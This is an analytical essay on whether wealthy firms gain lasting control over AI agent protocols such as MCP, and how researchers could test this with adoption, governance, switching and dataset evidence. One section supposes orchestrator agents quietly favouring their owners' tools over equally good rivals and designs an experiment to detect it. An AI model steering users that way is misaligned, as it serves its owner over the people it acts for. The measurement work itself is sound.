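It is limited mostly by its scale. Alps has about 10,750 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the computing power of an H100. That is less than 1% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and weather forecasters and other scientists also use Alps. The developers reported results close to those of the best fully open models, which were well behind the leading commercial models. Downloading a stronger open-weight model would be cheaper, but many of the best are Chinese, and the US government could pressure a country that uses them.

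Switzerland also depends on Nvidia for the chips and on TSMC to make them. An agent that uses Apertus still has to reach other companies' software, usually through MCP. Owning a model makes it easier for Switzerland to leave a supplier, but gives it no more say over MCP than any other user has.

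## What evidence would confirm or refute the claim?

The strongest evidence for the claim would show that rich companies' protocols spread further than equally good ones from small companies, that the rich companies then keep control of the rules, and that users who dislike the rules stay anyway. Public data can partly test the first two points. Testing the third requires bills, usage logs and contracts, which suppliers and their customers rarely publish.

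The table turns the four conditions into tests.

| Condition | Data | Comparison | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms hold most of the inputs | Each firm's chips, rented capacity, model use and engineers | HHI among firms in each market over time | Above 0.18 for several years, with the same leaders | Below 0.10, or leaders that soon lose their place |
| Others adopt those firms' rules because of that capital | All agent protocols since 2023, including failures | Similar protocols whose sponsors had different amounts of capital | Richer sponsors win more outside users | Capital makes little difference among similar protocols |
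| Adoption gives the firms continuing control | Proposed rule changes and what users did next; agents' choices of tools | Founders' and outsiders' similar proposals; owners' and rivals' equal tools | Founders win disputes and others comply at a cost; agents favour their owners' tools | Founders often lose, users ignore changes they dislike, and agents show no such preference |
| Leaving is costly | Customers' spending before and after their supplier's terms get worse | Affected customers and similar unaffected ones | Most stay, although an equally good rival is available | Many move within months |

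A company has to pass all four tests for the same standard. Nvidia's share of the chip market, for instance, is not evidence that Anthropic can control MCP. The first test mainly lacks figures on rented AI capacity and on which models businesses use. Competition authorities can often require companies to provide them, so this gap may be the easiest to close.

### Do richer sponsors' protocols spread further?

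To test the second condition, a researcher could list every agent protocol that had a public specification and working code between January 2023 and December 2025. They would record each protocol's launch date, openness and quality, along with its sponsor's capital at launch. The outcome would be how many organisations with no ties to the sponsor used the protocol two years after launch.

*A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017) took a similar approach to about 250 internet standards. It related their features to their odds of success and found, for example, that protocols requiring adoption across the whole internet faced greater challenges. For agent protocols, the model could be

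log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log₁₀(K) + c·D + d·O + e·Q

Here p is the chance of wide adoption, K is the sponsor's capital, D is the launch date, O is openness and Q is quality. The researcher would estimate the other letters from the data, and b, the coefficient on capital, is the one that matters for the claim. If b were 0.3, ten times as much capital would raise a protocol's chance from 20% to about 25%, which would give the claim little support. If b were 2, the same increase in capital would raise the chance to about 65%.

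The main difficulty is the small number of protocols. Suppose 10 of 20 protocols from rich sponsors succeeded, compared with 5 of 20 from small sponsors. The 95% confidence interval for that 25-point gap would run from about −4 to 54 points, so chance could explain even a doubled success rate.

Finding more protocols would help test the claim and could change the conclusion. *AgentRFC* (2026) checks five agent protocols against one list of security principles, which could form part of a quality score. One of the five protocols, the Agent Client Protocol, connects code editors to coding agents. It came from Zed, a small company that makes a code editor, but much richer companies now use it in their products, including JetBrains' editors, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

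Older protocols are less useful as evidence. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) compares MCP and A2A with FIPA ACL, a language for agents from around 2000. FIPA ACL defined the meaning of messages in formal logic, whereas the newer protocols use simple descriptions that a language model interprets. FIPA ACL came two decades before those models, so comparing it with the newer protocols can't separate the effect of their sponsors from the effect of the technology.

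It is also unclear whether a study should control for protocol quality. A rich company can hire better engineers, so its money may help a protocol spread by making it better. Comparing only protocols of equal quality would remove that part of capital's effect, so a study should report results both with and without the control. If capital had an effect only in the results without the control, rich companies would be winning by building better protocols, which is a much weaker form of the claim.

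### When success brings in the money

A successful protocol may also make its sponsor richer. Anthropic had $8 billion in commitments from Amazon when it released MCP, and two years later its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. A study that used the later figure would count money Anthropic earned after MCP had spread, some of it perhaps because of MCP.

Measuring capital before launch removes most of this problem. But investors also back companies they expect to succeed, so a company's talent might explain both its funding and its protocol's success. Better evidence would come from an unexpected change in funding, such as an investment that collapsed for reasons unrelated to the company's products. If protocols from companies that received their funding did much better than those from similar companies that lost it, capital would be the likely cause.

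The absence of failed protocols from the data is a bigger problem. Suppose large companies launched 20 protocols and small companies launched 200, and ten from each group survived. Someone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that size made no difference, although the success rates were 50% and 5%. Missing failures can also exaggerate the advantage of size, if large companies drop projects they never announced.

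Research on internet standards has the same problem. *RFC Evaluation 2018* (Huitema, 2021) studied 20 randomly chosen documents published in 2018 and suggested adding statistics on abandoned drafts. To find abandoned agent protocols, researchers would have to search archived websites, deleted product pages and old press releases, preferably before they knew which protocols had succeeded.

### Who gets changes accepted?

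The third condition concerns control after adoption. One test is to compare how often proposed changes to MCP and A2A are accepted when they come from the founding company's staff and when they come from outsiders. In an invented example, the founding company's staff have 60 of 100 proposals accepted and outsiders have 30 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 17 to 43 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the gap alone doesn't prove that the founding company controls the protocol.

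The founder's staff and outsiders may have proposed different kinds of changes. Suppose the maintainers accept 70% of small clarifications and 20% of new features, whoever writes them. If the founder's staff submit 80 clarifications and 20 features, the maintainers accept 56 + 4 = 60 of them. If outsiders submit 20 clarifications and 80 features, the maintainers accept 14 + 16 = 30. The staff's acceptance rate is then twice the outsiders', even though the maintainers treated both groups the same.

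Prior discussion could produce the same numbers. The founder's staff might have 200 ideas, talk them over with the maintainers and drop the 100 weakest before writing anything down. Sixty acceptances would then be 30% of their original ideas, the same rate as outsiders who submitted every idea. Expertise also matters, because people who have worked on a protocol for years probably know which changes will break it.

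A fairer study would match proposals by type, size, priority and the author's past contributions. It should also account for private discussions before submission, because access to the maintainers is itself a form of influence if only the founder's staff have it. Equal acceptance rates wouldn't rule out control, because outsiders might not propose changes they expect the maintainers to veto.

Proposals on which companies publicly disagree are the most informative. If the founder usually won these disputes, even when most other large users opposed it, that would support the claim. If the founder lost about as often as those users did, that would count against the claim.

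Comparing MCP with A2A would help to separate the effect of control from that of general skill. Anthropic founded MCP and Google founded A2A, so each company's staff are outsiders on the other's protocol. If each company did much better on its own protocol, a difference in overall engineering skill couldn't explain both results, though familiarity with their own protocols still could.

### Finding the rejected proposals

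MCP's public index is a poor sample for this study. The summary in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* lists 32 final proposals and four accepted ones, but none that failed. Researchers can recover some failures from GitHub, where authors submit proposals as pull requests. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) cites one, SEP-2200, which opened on 3 February 2026 and closed on 25 May without becoming part of MCP.

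Some proposals fail before any vote. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days is labeled "dormant" rather than rejected. In the invented example, 50 of the outsiders' 100 proposals might never find a sponsor. The maintainers would then have accepted 30 of the other 50, or 60%, the same rate as for the founder's staff, so the whole gap would have arisen before they decided anything. The project also reviews proposals in its priority areas faster and gives them the best chance of acceptance, so researchers should find out who chose those areas.

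Employers are hard to identify as well. The Model Context Protocol template asks for an author's name, email address and GitHub account, but not an employer. Den Delimarsky is now a lead maintainer at Anthropic, but GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* describes Delimarsky as a Microsoft engineer and a member of MCP's steering committee. Someone who used only current employers would credit Anthropic with work that Delimarsky did at Microsoft. A study also has to record people's roles separately from their employers, because Delimarsky was on MCP's steering committee while working for Microsoft. Delimarsky was both the author and the sponsor of one successful proposal (Delimarsky 2026, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*).

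### Testing whether names matter

Between 1999 and 2004, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) accidentally created a useful experiment. Its staff often shortened the list of authors to "et al." in emails announcing new proposals, mainly when they were overloaded before meetings, which hid some well-known authors' names more or less at random. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming, 2008) examines 12,342 proposals, including those that expired without publication. It compares the effect of hiding the name of someone who had chaired a working group with the effect of hiding a less prominent author's name.

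Hiding a prominent name reduced a proposal's chance of publication, while hiding a less prominent one made little difference. According to the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between the two groups. The effect disappeared for proposals that had passed an initial screening and received more scrutiny. The 2008 estimates were often imprecise, partly because the emails hid a chair's name in only 54 cases in one of the main comparisons.

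MCP's maintainers could run this experiment deliberately by circulating short summaries of new proposals and hiding the authors' names and employers on a random half. If hiding them made proposals from the founder's staff less likely to find a sponsor, but made no difference to outsiders' proposals, the founder's name would be helping its proposals. Anyone could still look up the authors on GitHub, so the test would probably understate the effect. It also wouldn't show whether people were responding to the company's wealth, its history with MCP or the author's reputation.

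Simcoe and colleagues also checked whether prominent authors had faced a lower standard. If so, others should have cited their published work less often, but the citation rates were similar. A similar test for MCP would count how many other companies used each accepted change a year later. Lower use of the founder's changes would suggest that the maintainers had held them to a lower standard. Averages can mislead, because a few very popular changes could hide many that the maintainers should have rejected.

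### Do users follow the new rules?

A company that controls a specification may still have little power if everyone ignores its changes. MCP replaced one method of carrying messages, known as SSE, with a newer one. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 27.9% of clients used the new method. Over half of the 8,401 projects in the study had little value or no active developers. Neglect may therefore explain some of the slow adoption, so researchers should count active projects separately.

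The July 2026 revision offers a cleaner test because it marked sampling for removal. Sampling lets a server use the host's model. In August, *Secret MCP* (2026) described a system that turns screenshots into design specifications and still relied on sampling. The paper noted that the system could call a model supplier directly instead. Researchers could track how many such projects make the change, and how much work and money it takes. Compliance would be evidence of control if active projects preferred the old rule and could have kept using it together. It would be much weaker evidence if most developers wanted the change.

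### Do customers leave when terms get worse?

To test the fourth condition, researchers could wait for a supplier to raise its price or restrict access, then compare the share of spending that affected firms move to other suppliers with the share that similar, unaffected firms move over the same months. They should record spending on models, clouds and orchestrators separately, since a firm might replace its model in a week and keep the same cloud for years.

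The size of the response matters more than whether anyone leaves. If a supplier earns a margin m on each dollar of sales and raises its price by a fraction p, the rise pays as long as the share of sales it loses, L, satisfies

L < p / (m + p)

If a supplier earns a margin of 40 cents on a one-dollar price and raises the price by 10%, it can lose up to 20% of its sales (0.1 / 0.5) before its profit falls. If it lost only 5%, its profit would rise by nearly a fifth. That would support the claim if the firms that stayed had an equally good alternative, which researchers could check by running both products on the firms' own tasks. A loss well above 20% would count against the claim.

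A supplier is more likely to raise prices where it thinks customers are stuck, so restrictions with an outside cause make better tests. For example, OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought the company, a purchase Cursor's customers had no part in. If most of them left Cursor to keep using OpenAI's models, that would suggest they were tied to the models. If they stayed and used another model, the coding tool probably mattered more to them.

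The European Union will provide another test when cloud switching fees end on 12 January 2027. A sharp rise in switching among European firms, compared with firms whose fees didn't change, would suggest that the fees had kept customers from switching. If switching changed little, the reason could be technical differences between providers, or customers could be satisfied with the provider they have. Researchers would need to survey firms that considered leaving as well as those that left.

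### Do agents favour their owners' tools?

Orchestrators allow a more direct test of power because researchers can experiment on them from outside. Researchers could build two booking tools that return the same results at the same price and speed, label one as the orchestrator owner's and the other as a rival's, and randomly swap the labels, order and descriptions. In 95% of runs of 1,000 independent requests, an orchestrator with no preference would choose the tool with the owner's label between about 469 and 531 times.

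Suppose Google's agent chose the Google label 650 times. It might have done so because Google is a familiar name in the text that trained the model. To test this, the researchers should give the same choices to agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If each of those agents also chose Google about 650 times, there would be no sign that Google's agent was favouring its owner. If each chose it 500 times, the extra 150 choices by Google's agent would be evidence of self-preference.

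The tests should cover the products customers use, because an agent may behave differently from the model behind it. Real tools also differ in quality, so people who don't know which company made each tool should judge the results. Even a clear preference would give the owner little lasting power if customers could easily turn it off and did.

### What the existing datasets cover

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest of the current datasets, linking MCP servers to projects that have set them up. The data cover 78,302 possible servers and 16,165 possible users, with almost 17 million records, including code changes, reviews and the tools that servers offer. The links come from 9,200 entries in configuration files, of which the researchers could match 5,975 to a server.

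The dataset records that RedisInsight, a tool for working with databases, has the reference GitHub server in its configuration. This shows that somebody set up the connection, but not how often anyone uses it. The dataset covers only MCP, so it can't be used to test why some protocols fail. It has no prices, contracts or private repositories, and its creators haven't yet measured how accurately they identified servers and matched them to users.

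The dataset may be most useful for studying changes to the rules. The researchers exported it on 23 June 2026, five weeks before MCP's largest revision, and it includes 662,693 software dependencies along with any version limits developers had set. Repeating the collection in mid-2027 could show which projects had moved to the new version.

Other datasets are better for particular purposes. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) contains only 2,297 projects but verifies them from their code. Chidambaram and colleagues checked a random sample of 380 projects from their larger collection and judged 96.8% to be genuine. They also found 384 projects older than MCP, so a project's creation date doesn't always show when it adopted the protocol.

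Contributor counts also need to be read with care. The Agentic AI Foundation credits MCP with 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organisations, but it dates the first code change to July 2019, more than five years before MCP's release, so the total may include work on older software. A Linux Foundation tool that ranks organisations by their contributions could help identify contributors' employers, but contribution counts are a weak guide to who controls a protocol.

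Public repositories also leave out what happens in private, such as a phone call between two maintainers, a discount for adopting a protocol or a company's internal reasons for rejecting one. Researchers may not be able to see the tools on a public server either, if it requires a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests a permanent public log of each server's tool descriptions. Researchers could then see when a tool changed, but to see who called it they would need records from the hosts, perhaps with customers' names removed.

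### Would a coordination-friction index help?

Gondauri and Batiashvili propose an index of "coordination friction", meaning the costs that stop people and machines from acting together efficiently and legitimately. It has seven components:

- delays
- disputes and failed matches
- the cost of model errors
- protocol failures
- gaps in audit records
- energy or infrastructure bottlenecks
- the burden of human intervention

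A researcher would put each component on a common scale, weight it and combine the results into an index. Gondauri and Batiashvili leave open whether the weights should be equal, set by experts or derived from data. They suggest testing the index in sectors such as finance, logistics and healthcare administration, which already keep many of the necessary records.

That choice can decide which system scores better. Suppose the index is a weighted average and a lower score is better. System A scores 0.2 for delays and 0.8 for audit gaps, system B scores 0.7 and 0.2, and both score 0.4 on the other five components. With equal weights, B is slightly better, at 0.41 against 0.43. If delays get a weight of 0.4 and each of the other components gets 0.1, A is better, at 0.36 against 0.50. A bank and its regulator could each choose sensible weights and disagree about which system works better.

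The index's components also overlap, so it might count one fault three times if a protocol failure causes both a delay and a dispute. Gondauri and Batiashvili would check the index against settlement times, error costs and service interruptions, but these are close to what the index already contains. They also consider it essential that people can overrule machines, yet a firm could improve its score on the human intervention component by removing people from the process.

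The larger problem for the question of power is that the index measures the cost of coordination, not who sets the rules. A single company could run a fast, reliable protocol with few disputes, change it at will and charge high fees, yet still get an excellent score because the index has no component for fees. An open protocol that fifty companies governed might score worse because its software failed more often. Klein and Wieczorek's predictions about the cost of adding agents also don't cover who sets the rules.

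The index could still help if researchers calculated it separately for each company using a protocol. Suppose a rule change left friction at 0.3 for the founder and its partners but raised it from 0.3 to 0.5 for their rivals. That would suggest the new rule favoured the founder. The rejected proposals and maintainers' discussions might then show whether the rivals had tried to stop it.
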